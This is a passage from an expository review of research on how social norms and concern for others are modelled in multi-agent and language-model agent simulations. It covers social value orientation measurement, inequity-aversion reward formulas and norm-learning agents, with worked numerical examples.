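Few people care only about freedom or only about health, so Tzeng and colleagues also ran a version with mixed values, in which agents gave a weight of 0.7 to one value and 0.3 to the other. Exanna's social experience fell to 0.65, because even an agent that mostly values freedom now loses something on health grounds by going without a mask. The other two societies fell further, to 0.53 and 0.52, so Exanna's lead grew slightly. The acceptance result weakened. Exanna agents had 63.2% of their explanations accepted, against 60.8% when agents shared everything, and with only five runs that difference wasn't statistically significant. Agents in all three societies also departed from their goals about twice as often, since mixed values bring the two options closer together.

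An Exanna agent knows more about the other person than the earlier agents do. Tzeng and colleagues assume that it can identify what the listener values, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The agent uses this knowledge to choose which reasons to give and to anticipate feedback. But its health payoff measures how safe the agent itself feels, and no payoff represents what an infection would do to the listener.

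Tzeng's 2023 dissertation, *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence*, covers Noe, Exanna and an early version of Nest. In it, Tzeng recognises the gap and offers Fleur, the design centred on concern for others, as a way to fill it.

### Norms among language-model agents

The reward table of a Noe or Nest agent shows whose outcomes it includes. An agent that runs on a large language model has no such table unless its instructions supply one. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had language models share a fishing lake without telling them how their actions affected their payoffs.

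In each round, an agent decides how hard to fish, and its catch depends on its effort and the remaining stock. It can pay to punish another agent, and it sees how a few others have fared. Each agent then proposes a norm in its own words, the group votes, and the winning text goes to everyone. Behind the scenes, the simulation updates each agent's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth + catch − food eaten − cost of punishing − penalty received

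An agent starves if its wealth falls below zero. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, the first agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed. In an initial test with ten simple rule-based agents, switching off punishment after 15 rounds made the fishery collapse sooner.

They then tested seven language models, all since superseded, and gave each agent a starting belief that was either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish. When fish regrew slowly, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones, while the smaller models collapsed early either way. When fish regrew quickly, smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds whatever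 their starting beliefs. With fast regrowth, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival and the mix of starting beliefs for 2%.

Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see what sustained cooperation. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others' success lasted 16.2 rounds, compared with an average of 21.0. Groups that could only learn from others' success lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups that could only vote lasted 27.1. With voting alone, groups that began selfish lasted 38.2 rounds, perhaps because selfish agents that copy successful neighbours end up copying overfishers. GPT-4o was an exception and lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone. An explicit shared rule therefore seems to have sustained cooperation better than imitation did. All these versions kept punishment, so the experiment doesn't show how much the language models responded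 to one another's sanctions.

Other work suggests that language-model agents use punishment erratically. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a game in which twelve agents decide how much to give one another. When punishment was available, Claude agents used it sparingly and did somewhat better, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. The same paper and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discuss experiments by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), in which language-model agents talking to one another developed Axelrod's metanorm of punishing those who fail to punish cheats. But when the agents were very bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with almost everyone cheating. Agents in those runs punished the punishers, apparently because they saw punishment as disruptive. *In Search of Machine Normativity* concludes that nobody can predict the norms of such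 a society from its payoffs alone, because the models' training and instructions also affect what they treat as being at stake.

An earlier study, *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024), gave conversation an even larger role. It placed ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simulated café for two days. Three of them campaigned for norms. The rest picked up norms from conversations and observation, checked them against those they already held, and took them into account when planning. There were no formal sanctions. In all five runs, every agent came to accept and follow norms against indoor smoking and loud talking. Both norms were surely in the models' training text, so tipping is a better test. The agents began evenly split on it, with two of the three campaigners in favour, and the norm of tipping prevailed in every run. Each run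 took about a week and cost over $500, which helps explain why there were only five.

Carlos, one of the ten agents, liked to smoke wherever he pleased. When Tamara, who is sensitive to smoke, told him about the harm it does, he apologised and put out his cigarette, but he lit another twelve minutes later. Abigail, a campaigner, then told him that the café strictly prohibited smoking. Within minutes he had stored the rule as his own, and the next day he reminded someone else of it. The second conversation may have worked because it cited a rule rather than Tamara's health, or simply because it was the second, and one agent's case isn't enough to tell which.

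## How is concern for others measured and written into an agent's reward?

When Tamara told Carlos that his smoke bothered her, his response could have depended on how much weight he gave her comfort. Psychologists usually express that weight, a person's social value orientation (SVO), as an angle. Programmers later adopted the angle to modify an artificial agent's reward.

### Six questions and an angle

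Griesinger and Livingston represented the idea geometrically in 1973. They put a person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis, so that every way of dividing a sum is a point and every motive is a direction. At 0°, the person wants more for themselves and ignores the other's outcome. At 45°, they weigh both outcomes equally. At 90°, they care only about the other's outcome, and at −45° they count the other's gain as a loss. Together, all the directions form the SVO ring.

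Many studies use a simpler test, the Triple Dominance Measure. One of its nine questions offers a choice between 500 points each (prosocial), 560 for oneself and 300 for the other (individualistic), or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other (competitive). Anyone who gives at least six answers of one type gets that label, but the test doesn't measure how prosocial someone is.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test that does. In their Slider Measure, a respondent answers six questions by picking a point on a line of possible splits with an anonymous other person. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, lay out one of the six in nine steps:

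| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You receive | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 93 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 85 |
| Other receives | 50 | 54 | 59 | 63 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 81 | 85 |

Moving from the left end to the right costs the respondent 15 points and gives the other person 35. Suppose that Felix, from the mask example, stops in the middle, and that his full set of answers is as follows (his own points come first in each pair):

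| Item | One end | Other end | Felix's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 68, 58 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 81, 69 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 93, 68 |

Felix gives himself 85.3 points on average and the other person 69.2. The ring in this test is centred on the point (50, 50), so the next step is to subtract 50 from each mean:

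SVO angle = arctan((mean for other − 50) / (mean for self − 50)) = arctan(19.2 / 35.3) ≈ 28.5°

Murphy and colleagues classify people who score between 22.45° and 57.15°, including Felix, as prosocial. Altruists score above 57.15°, individualists between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitive people below −12.04°. The boundaries look odd because the six lines cover only part of the ring. Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61°, not 90°, and a perfectly competitive person scores −16°.

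### Does the angle last, and does it predict anything?

In the first trial, which used a lottery to pay some participants according to their choices, about 59% of classifications were prosocial and 35% individualistic. Forty-six people took the Slider Measure twice, a week apart. Their two angles had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 89% stayed in the same category. The older, 24-question Ring Measure had a correlation of only 0.60.

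Later studies found less stability. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, gave the test to a random subset of a representative Dutch panel every month for six months, starting with 495 people. The correlations between months ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, and the average angle was 28.4°, almost the same as Felix's. They had dropped about 14% of the responses as inconsistent, which probably raised the correlations. They advise against sorting people into categories, because small movements across a boundary make the trait look less stable than it is.

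De Matos Fernandes and colleagues collected earlier results, including a correlation of 0.60 over three months among 86 students. In one study, the correlation over a week was 0.75 when the points were hypothetical but only 0.35 when they were worth money. The second group had just 62 members, but the result matters for predicting what people do when generosity costs them money. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* reports that the Slider Measure was the most stable of three tests. However, it sorts random answers unevenly across the categories, so careless respondents could distort a survey's estimate of how prosocial people are.

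SVO modestly predicts cooperation. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the test and then play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated. The correlation between SVO angle and cooperation was 0.24. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30. It was 0.39 when participants were unpaid and 0.23 when they were paid. It was also slightly stronger in games about contributing to a common pool (0.29) than in games about taking from one (0.22).

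In a larger review, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) compared 51 personality traits as predictors of generous or cooperative behaviour in economic games. SVO was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.26 across 248 samples and 42,779 people, followed by proneness to guilt (0.22) and honesty-humility (0.20). SVO's correlation still accounts for only about 7% of the variation in what people do. Results also varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from no correlation to one of 0.53. Thielmann and colleagues point out that SVO has an advantage over the other traits because its tests consist of hypothetical choices much like those in the games.

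Part of the remaining variation comes from what people expect of others. Pletzer and colleagues combined 33 studies and found that prosocial people expect more cooperation from others than individualists and competitors do. These expectations explain part of the link between SVO and cooperation, and even individualistic and competitive people cooperate more when they expect their partner to. So an agent with a realistic SVO angle but the wrong beliefs about other agents would still behave wrongly.

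### From an angle to a reward

The simplest way to make a reinforcement-learning agent care about others is to change its reward. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use this formula:

new reward = own reward × cos θ + mean reward of the others × sin θ

For SVO angles θ from 0° up to 90°, tan θ is how much of its own reward the agent would give up to raise the others' mean reward by one. This amount is 0 at 0°, about 0.54 at 28.5° and 1 at 45°.

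Suppose that wearing a mask leaves Felix with 4 and Elliot with 8, while going without leaves Felix with 6 and Elliot, who may fall ill, with 1. The four standard types would score the two options like this:

| Type | θ | Mask (4, 8) | No mask (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | 0° | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 8.49 | 4.95 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| Competitive | −45° | −2.83 | 3.54 |

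The prosocial and altruistic agents wear the mask, and the other two don't. Between 0° and 45°, the choice changes at about 16°, the angle at which Felix becomes willing to give up 2 to spare Elliot a loss of 7.

The angle that the Slider Measure gives for Felix and the angle θ in the formula are different quantities, so the first can't simply be used as the second. The formula is linear, so an agent that maximises it chooses one end of each slider unless it is indifferent between all the points. All agents with θ above 0° and up to about 22° would give the same six answers and score 7.8°. Those with θ from just over 23° to just under 45° would all score 37.1°. Felix chose compromises on items 4, 5 and 6 that neither kind of agent would choose.

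This matters for real people because 7.8° was the most common score in the trial by Murphy and colleagues. Someone gets this score by taking as much as possible for themselves, but giving the other person 85 instead of 15 when their own payoff is the same either way. A person with this score might have a θ of 5° or 20°, and the formula predicts that they would leave the mask off at 5° and wear it at 20°.

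Using the mean of others' rewards gives each person less weight as the group grows. If Felix is in a room with Elliot and nine people who are immune, his mask still saves Elliot 7 but raises the others' mean reward by only 0.7, so Felix would need an angle of about 71° to put it on. A designer could use the sum of the others' rewards instead, but then trivial gains to enough people could outweigh any loss to Felix.

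### Two splits with the same score

A more basic limit of the formula is that no angle can make an equal split of a fixed total the agent's favourite. Suppose an agent can keep 10 and leave the other with nothing, take 5 each, or give the other all 10. At 45° the two weights are equal, so the score depends only on the total, and all three splits score 7.07. Below 45° the agent prefers (10, 0), and above 45° it prefers (0, 10). This happens because the score of (5, 5) is always the average of the other two scores.

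Many people care about equality. In 1999 the psychologist Paul Van Lange proposed that prosocial people seek both a large joint outcome and an equal one. Pletzer and colleagues use a looser version, in which they may pursue either aim or both. One could represent Van Lange's account by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the gap between the two parties' outcomes. Even a small penalty would break the tie between (5, 5) and (10, 0), because it would leave the reward for (5, 5) at 7.07 and lower the reward for (10, 0).

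The first six slider items can't separate a preference for equality from a preference for the largest total, so Murphy and colleagues designed nine more to do so. They placed 79 consistently prosocial people on a scale from 0 (always chose the most equal split) to 1 (always chose the largest total). The most common pattern, found in 29%, was to maximise the total. They say that 54% were closer to the equality end, but they also report a median of 0.571, which would put more than half closer to the other end. The two figures can't both be right. Either way, people who look equally prosocial from their angle on the main test differ considerably in what they want.

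### Guilt, envy and the worse-off person

Economists have formulas that treat being ahead differently from being behind. The best known is the inequity-aversion model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, write it for a group of N players as:

utility = own payoff − α/(N − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead) − β/(N − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are behind)

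The α term is a rough model of envy and the β term a rough model of guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is usually larger than β, meaning people mind being behind more than being ahead, although later evidence is mixed. With two players, the first player values (5, 5) at 5 and (10, 0) at 10 − 10β, so they prefer the equal split if β is above 0.5.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed an alternative in 2002. In the two-person version, a player's utility is:

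- (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × other's payoff, when the player is ahead
- (1 − σ) × own payoff + σ × other's payoff, when the player is behind

(A further term, left out here, reduces the weight on someone who has behaved badly.) This gives 5 for the equal split and 10 − 10ρ for the unequal one, so it agrees with Fehr and Schmidt's model whenever ρ equals β. The two models differ over what happens when the player is behind. Envy in Fehr and Schmidt's model amounts to a negative σ, whereas Charness and Rabin allow σ to be positive, so that a player still values gains to someone who is already better off. A third split, (4, 12), separates them. The parameters here are only for illustration:

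| Rule | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | (4, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO formula, θ = 45° | 7.07 | 7.07 | 11.31 |
| Fehr–Schmidt, α = 0.8, β = 0.6 | 4 | 5 | −2.4 |
| Charness–Rabin, ρ = 0.6, σ = 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 5.6 |

A player in Charness and Rabin's model gives up 1 so that the other can gain 7, whereas an envious player takes the equal split. For larger groups, Charness and Rabin also proposed a version that combines the player's own payoff with the total payoff and that of the worst-off person, which brings Rawls's maximin principle into a model of what people want.

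The choice of formula also affects whether an agent reciprocates cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Madhushani and colleagues use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. With the SVO formula and these payoffs, an agent below about 14° always defects and one above about 34° always cooperates. An agent between those angles does best by cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators, whereas Pletzer and colleagues found that people cooperate more when they expect cooperation. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player with β above 0.4 cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, which matches the direction of that finding.

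### Guilty and envious apple-pickers

Hughes and colleagues put Fehr and Schmidt's two terms into reinforcement-learning agents in 2018. Groups of five agents collected apples in two simulated games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more unpicked apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point of reward to fine another agent 50. Nobody programmed a norm about cleaning, picking or fining.

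Because agents collect apples at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, rather than rewards at a single instant. One extra apple can therefore cause guilt for many steps, which may be why a β of only 0.05 worked best, alongside an α of 5. In the simple two-person formula, (10, 0) would still be worth 9.5 with a β that low, so the agent would keep everything.

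Selfish agents did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Guilt solved Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned up and the total harvest was large. Envy didn't help there, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many, though the fines consumed much of what the group gained.

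Timing explains much of the effect. Overpicking brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting the two. Guilt and envy respond to the immediate gain, so they give the agent a signal before the damage occurs. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. An agent that could foresee the orchard's collapse might need less of either.

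These agents react to unequal rewards, whereas the normative agents of earlier designs react to broken rules. A Noe agent gets angry when someone breaks the queuing rule, whoever gains from it. An envious apple-picker reacts to being behind, so it has as much motive to fine an agent that was lucky as one that stripped a patch of its apples. Guilty agents are also easy to exploit. They kept Cleanup going only when they made up a large share of the group, and Hughes and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

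A smaller test more closely resembled the choice between (10, 0) and (5, 5). One agent had all the apples and could press a button that sent its uneaten apples to another agent. Selfish agents never pressed the button, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In another version, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, even though they gained nothing.

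### Mixing people who care more and less

Hughes and colleagues mostly gave agents in a group the same preferences or tested a single exception. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied SVO within populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. They didn't use the cosine formula. Each of their agents had a target angle, and the reward was:

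new reward = own reward − w × |target angle − arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward)|

The arctan term is the angle of the split that occurred. At a target of 45°, the agent is penalized for (10, 0) but not for (5, 5), so this version does favor equality. But the penalty depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so it is the same for (1, 1) as for (100, 100). "A 45° agent" therefore values the total in one paper and an even split in another.

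McKee and colleagues trained populations in which every agent had the same angle and others in which the angles varied around a mean, with a standard deviation of between 5.6° and 11.3°. They used Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Equality in these results runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1:

| Population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
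|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The populations of pure altruists produced a lot of reward, but most of it went to a few agents. Every agent was trying to leave the apples to the others, but some had to collect them, so most agents settled into serving the group while a minority specialised in collecting the rewards. The median agent had a higher return in the mixed populations than in the purely altruistic ones, with 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

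McKee and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the best mixed populations had a mean of 75° and the study included no uniform population at that angle. At 45°, the only mean both kinds of population share, the mixed populations' totals were slightly higher, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles helped the median agent only in Harvest, and mainly when the mean was high. The results are better evidence for the benefits of strong but incomplete concern for others in these games than for the benefits of diversity.

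The uniform 45° populations harvested almost nothing in Cleanup, although human groups often solve problems of this kind, so this method may not simulate ordinary people well. The value of w may be partly responsible. McKee and colleagues chose the one that produced the highest totals among pure altruists, and a different value might have suited the 45° agents better.

In two of the successful mixed populations, an agent's angle predicted its behaviour. Agents with higher angles were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, and they kept further from one another, which spread the picking across patches. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and left to clean while there were still apples to pick. None of the agents represented a rule or expected others to follow one, though an observer might call these habits norms.

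Madhushani and colleagues later used the cosine formula to produce a varied set of training partners. They trained agents with different angles in four games, choosing the angles for variety rather than from people's questionnaire answers. They then froze these agents and trained a selfish agent against them. In games with more than one stable outcome, such as the Stag Hunt, where cooperating gives the highest reward, but only if both players do it, the selfish agent learned to adjust to its partner. This helped it with some partners it had not trained with. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to play the same way with every partner and did poorly with new ones. Other researchers have since given an SVO to an agent that also reasons about norms, and to agents that run on language models.

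## What do these agents leave out about social preferences?

The apple-picking agents respond to one another's rewards but have no norms, while most normative agents have no setting for how much weight they give to others' interests. Tzeng and colleagues presented Fleur in 2022 as a response to this gap. They cited Verhagen's thesis and Elessar as earlier work that used values and theories of sociality, but wrote that social value orientation (SVO), as a preference that an agent has in a social context, had "not been fully explored".

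That wording is cautious and hard to dispute. A few paragraphs later they make the stronger claim that a list of related designs "do not consider" SVO. This is true of the term but less so of the idea. Poros agents gave weight to their neighbours' payoffs in 2018, ELVIRA agents earn points for adopting a friend's choice, and McKee and colleagues gave each of their agents its own SVO angle in 2020.

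### Checking the comparison table

Tzeng and colleagues support the claim with a table of six designs:

| Design | Adaptivity | Empathy | Shares information | What it models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleur | Yes | Yes | No | Preferences, emotions, context |
| Poros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Context |
| Elessar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Values, value preferences, context |
| ELVIRA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preferences, values |
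| Serramia and colleagues' regulator | Yes | No | No | Values |
| Noe | No | No | No | Emotions |

The table has no column for social preferences, so it can't show that the other designs lack them. It lists "preferences" for both Fleur and ELVIRA, but ELVIRA's are mostly about who can see a photograph. Verhagen's agents, one of the two examples behind the claim, aren't in the table. Tzeng and colleagues don't define adaptivity or empathy, which makes some entries hard to check. The "no" for Fleur under information sharing is also questionable. Tzeng and colleagues say Fleur agents estimate others' payoffs by observation, but in their algorithm each agent also observes its partner's SVO angle before acting, which people don't display.

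### Three things that could be missing

The claim could mean that earlier agents lack a weight on other people's outcomes that varies between users. Frank might give up a lot for his uncle Harold, while another nephew would give up nothing. It could also mean that they lack a weight that changes with context, so that Frank protects Harold but not a nearby stranger. Or it could mean that nobody has explained how such a weight combines with a norm when both affect the same decision.

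| Design | Weight differs between people | Weight changes with context | Weight combines with norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhagen's agents | No, the autonomy value weighs opinions | No | No |
| BOID | No, a wish to help ranks like any other desire | No | No |
| Poros | Only between societies | No | Partly, since others' payoffs reflect their approval |
| Elessar | No, everyone counts fully | No, only people's values change | No |
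| ELVIRA | Roughly, through the ranking of values | No | No norms |
| Noe | No | No | No |
| Guilty and envious apple-pickers | In some groups | Only with who is ahead | No norms |
| McKee and colleagues' agents | Yes | No | No norms |
| RAWL·E | No, all get the same bonus | Only with who is worst off | No |
| Fleur | Yes | No, the angle is fixed at the start | By adding a payoff for compliance |

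The claim is weakest on differences between people, because several designs already represented these in some form. It is stronger on the other two points. No design in the table, including Fleur, has a weight that depends on who the other person is.

In the mask example from the SVO formula, wearing a mask lowers Felix's payoff by 2 and spares Elliot a loss of 7, so Felix wears one if λ, the weight he puts on Elliot's outcome relative to his own, is above 2/7, or about 0.29. If we combine this weight with a mask norm, and complying is worth 1 to Felix, the threshold falls to 1/7, or about 0.14. The norm therefore changes the behaviour only of people whose λ lies between 0.14 and 0.29.

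Simple addition may be the wrong account, because the value of complying with a norm could itself depend on λ. People who care about others might take a norm more seriously because they understand its purpose, or break it more readily when following it would hurt someone.

### How much does Frank care about Harold?

Elessar's Times Square case shows how much the missing weight can matter. The calculation here is illustrative and was not made by Ajmeri and colleagues. Suppose Frank's agent multiplies all of Harold's weights by λ, so that Harold doesn't count at λ = 0 and counts as much as Frank at λ = 1. Everything else stays the same, including k = 0.5, which gives total loss and largest single loss equal importance.

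If Frank tells everyone, Harold's lost privacy now costs 4λ instead of 4, so the total loss is 0.5 + 4λ. Telling only Grace still costs Frank 5 in total, with a largest single loss of 2. The option with the lower score, Q, is better:

| λ | Q for telling everyone | Q for telling only Grace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1.25 | 0.63 | 0 |

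When λ is below 0.5, telling everyone has the smaller total loss and the smaller maximum loss, so the agent tells everyone. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the two options tie. Above 0.75, telling only Grace scores better, but whether it is the only option the agent can choose again depends on the threshold h. With the usual default for h, the agent could still choose either option until λ reached 1.125.

VIKOR's rescaling causes the tie. In that range, telling only Grace has the largest total loss of the three options and the smallest single loss, and the formula turns these into 1 and 0 regardless of the size of the differences. Frank could care 50% more about Harold, moving from 0.5 to 0.75, without changing the choice. If the agent added up weighted utilities instead, it would switch only once, at 0.75.

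Elessar fixes λ at 1 for everyone, which corresponds to an SVO angle of 45°. That may suit an assistant meant to be fair, but not a simulation meant to predict what nephews do.

A designer could get the same effect by lowering Harold's weights, but each weight would then combine how much Harold values something with how much his nephew cares about Harold. A weight of 2 on Harold's privacy might describe a relaxed uncle with a devoted nephew, or a very private uncle whose nephew only half cares. If Harold then became more anxious about his privacy, the agent wouldn't know how much to change the weight.

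### Could norms do the work alone?

The opposing view is that agents don't need a weight on others, because people who look considerate are following norms. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, warn against conflating social preferences with social norms. In their account, a social preference is a stable disposition towards some principle, such as equality, that the theorist has chosen in advance. A social norm belongs to a particular group and situation, and people prefer to follow it only if they know that the rule applies, believe that enough others will follow it, and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it too.

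Bicchieri's formula for someone who meets these conditions is:

utility = own payoff − k × (largest loss that breaking the norm causes to anyone who follows it)

Here k is the person's sensitivity to the norm. Suppose a mask norm applies and Elliot follows it. Felix gets 4 if he wears a mask and 6 − 7k if he doesn't, because Elliot then loses 7. He wears the mask if k is above 2/7, which is also the threshold for λ. Whenever a norm requires the act that is better for the one other person involved, k and λ have the same effect on the choice, so watching Felix in that situation can't show which of them he has.

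Following norms and caring about others lead to different behavior when the expectations disappear. If Felix believes that everyone has stopped wearing masks and nobody minds, the norm term drops out and he takes his off, but he keeps it on if he cares about Elliot. The norm account can also explain why people are kind only if they expect kindness in return, which a fixed concern for others' outcomes can't.

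Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, go further and treat social preferences as special cases of norm-following. Their formula is:

utility = own payoff + φ × η

The number φ is a person's propensity to follow norms, and η, which runs from −1 to 1, is how appropriate an outcome is. The value of η is derived from people's dissatisfaction with each possible outcome, not assumed. A person's dissatisfaction with an outcome is the sum of how much better they would have done under each alternative that suits them more. The norm is the outcome with the least dissatisfaction when everyone's is added together.

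The discussion of the SVO formula used three splits, (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10). With (10, 0), the second player could have had 5 more or 10 more, so the total dissatisfaction is 15. The same is true of (0, 10) with the roles reversed. With (5, 5), each player could have had 5 more, so the total is 10. The equal split is therefore the norm, with η = 1, and the other two have η = −1. The first player chooses the equal split if 5 + φ is greater than 10 − φ, which is true when φ is above 2.5, whereas no SVO angle could make it that player's favourite.

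### When the menu changes the choice

In this theory, the options that people turn down help determine what is appropriate. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov apply it to an experiment by John List (2007), in which people had $5 and decided how much to give to someone else. In one version they could only give. In others they could also take up to $1 or up to $5 from the other person. The theory puts the norm at the midpoint of the range, so it predicts a norm of giving $2.50 when people can only give, $2 when they can also take $1, and nothing when they can also take $5. Many people gave $2.50 when they could only give, and many gave nothing when they could take $5. When they could take $1, they gave less than when they could only give, but without a clear peak at $2.

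This is hard to explain with any fixed weight on outcomes. Someone who prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing should still prefer it when stealing becomes an option, because both outcomes are still available and unchanged.

A trust experiment by McCabe and colleagues (2003) supports the same conclusion. The second player chose between 25 for each player and a split of 15 for the first player and 30 for themselves. When the first player had passed up a safe 20 each to give them that choice, 65% chose the equal split, compared with 33% when the first player had no safe option. Under a fixed λ, the second player should choose the equal split in both cases if λ is above 0.5, since they give up 5 so that the other gains 10. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's terms, the unequal split causes 10 more dissatisfaction than the equal one when the safe option exists but only 5 more when it doesn't, so the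 norm favoring the equal split is weaker without it.

These experiments are strong evidence against a fixed weight, but weaker evidence against social preferences in general. Second players may have cared more about someone who had just trusted them, which could be explained by a weight that changes with context, the second possible omission.

The norm theory is also flexible enough to fit opposing choices. In experiments where one allocation gave the largest total and another gave the most to the poorest person, people split roughly evenly between the two. Under Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model, the most appropriate choice is the largest total if dissatisfaction is measured in money, and helping the poorest if money is assumed to matter more to people who have less. They regard both as legitimate ways to think about what is appropriate. They also extend the model to kin and in-groups by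 giving some people's dissatisfaction more weight than others'. These are again weights on other people's outcomes, but they belong to the shared norm rather than to Frank.

### Conformity among 1,229 players

Some of the best evidence for a norm-based account comes from two very large Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, with 625 and 604 people. Each person chose once per round whether to cooperate with all their neighbours in a network, for 52 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 7, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, fitted a learning model to the results. Each round changes a player's inclination to cooperate by:

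(effect of cooperating on own payoff) + h × (pull of the norm)

The norm's influence on a player depends on whether they have just cooperated, what share of their neighbours did, and the interaction between the two. The model does not represent the neighbours' payoffs, but it still reproduces the fall in cooperation from about 60% to about 35%. It also reproduces the tendency of people who have just cooperated to do so again if more of their neighbours cooperated too.

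A fixed concern for others (a constant positive λ) again predicts the opposite. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth 7λ − 3 against a cooperator and 10λ against a defector, so people should be more willing to cooperate when their neighbours defect.

But the fit is limited evidence for the model, because Realpe-Gómez and colleagues estimated its parameters from the same experiments they then compared it with, and they didn't test it against a model with social preferences. Their "norm conformity" is a response to a player's own last move and the neighbours' moves, which might equally be habit or reciprocity. Nobody asked the players what they thought they ought to do. The simplified model also has a single representative player, so it can't represent some people caring more than others.

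### Learning norms without caring about anyone

Agents can also keep norms going without any concern for one another, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) showed in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. Their agents pick apples for their own reward in a world with territories and a river that needs cleaning. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms, and works out what those norms are by Bayesian inference. If another agent walks past an apple it could have eaten, a rule against eating there becomes more probable. The agent then maximises:

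own reward − (expected cost of breaking the norms it believes in)

In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It considered 68 possible norms and learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error can need millions. Groups with the norms collected more apples and ruined fewer fields, and no agent punished another.

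These agents care about norms, so they don't need to care about one another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build in a penalty for violations, and they say their work concerns how agents learn what the norms are, not why they comply. Without concern for outcomes, agents can also adopt useless norms. When three agents started with no norms and learned from one another, they converged on a shared set, but many of the norms served no purpose. An agent has little reason to drop a useless norm if the penalty for breaking it is the same as for a useful one.

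If people do have social preferences, the learning method also has a problem because it treats an act against self-interest as a sign of a norm. An agent that watched Felix put on a mask for Elliot's sake would conclude that a rule required it. Even in a world without kindness, the newcomer learned too many norms. By the end, the others followed only about a third of the norms it had come to believe in.

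### Values and norms against human data

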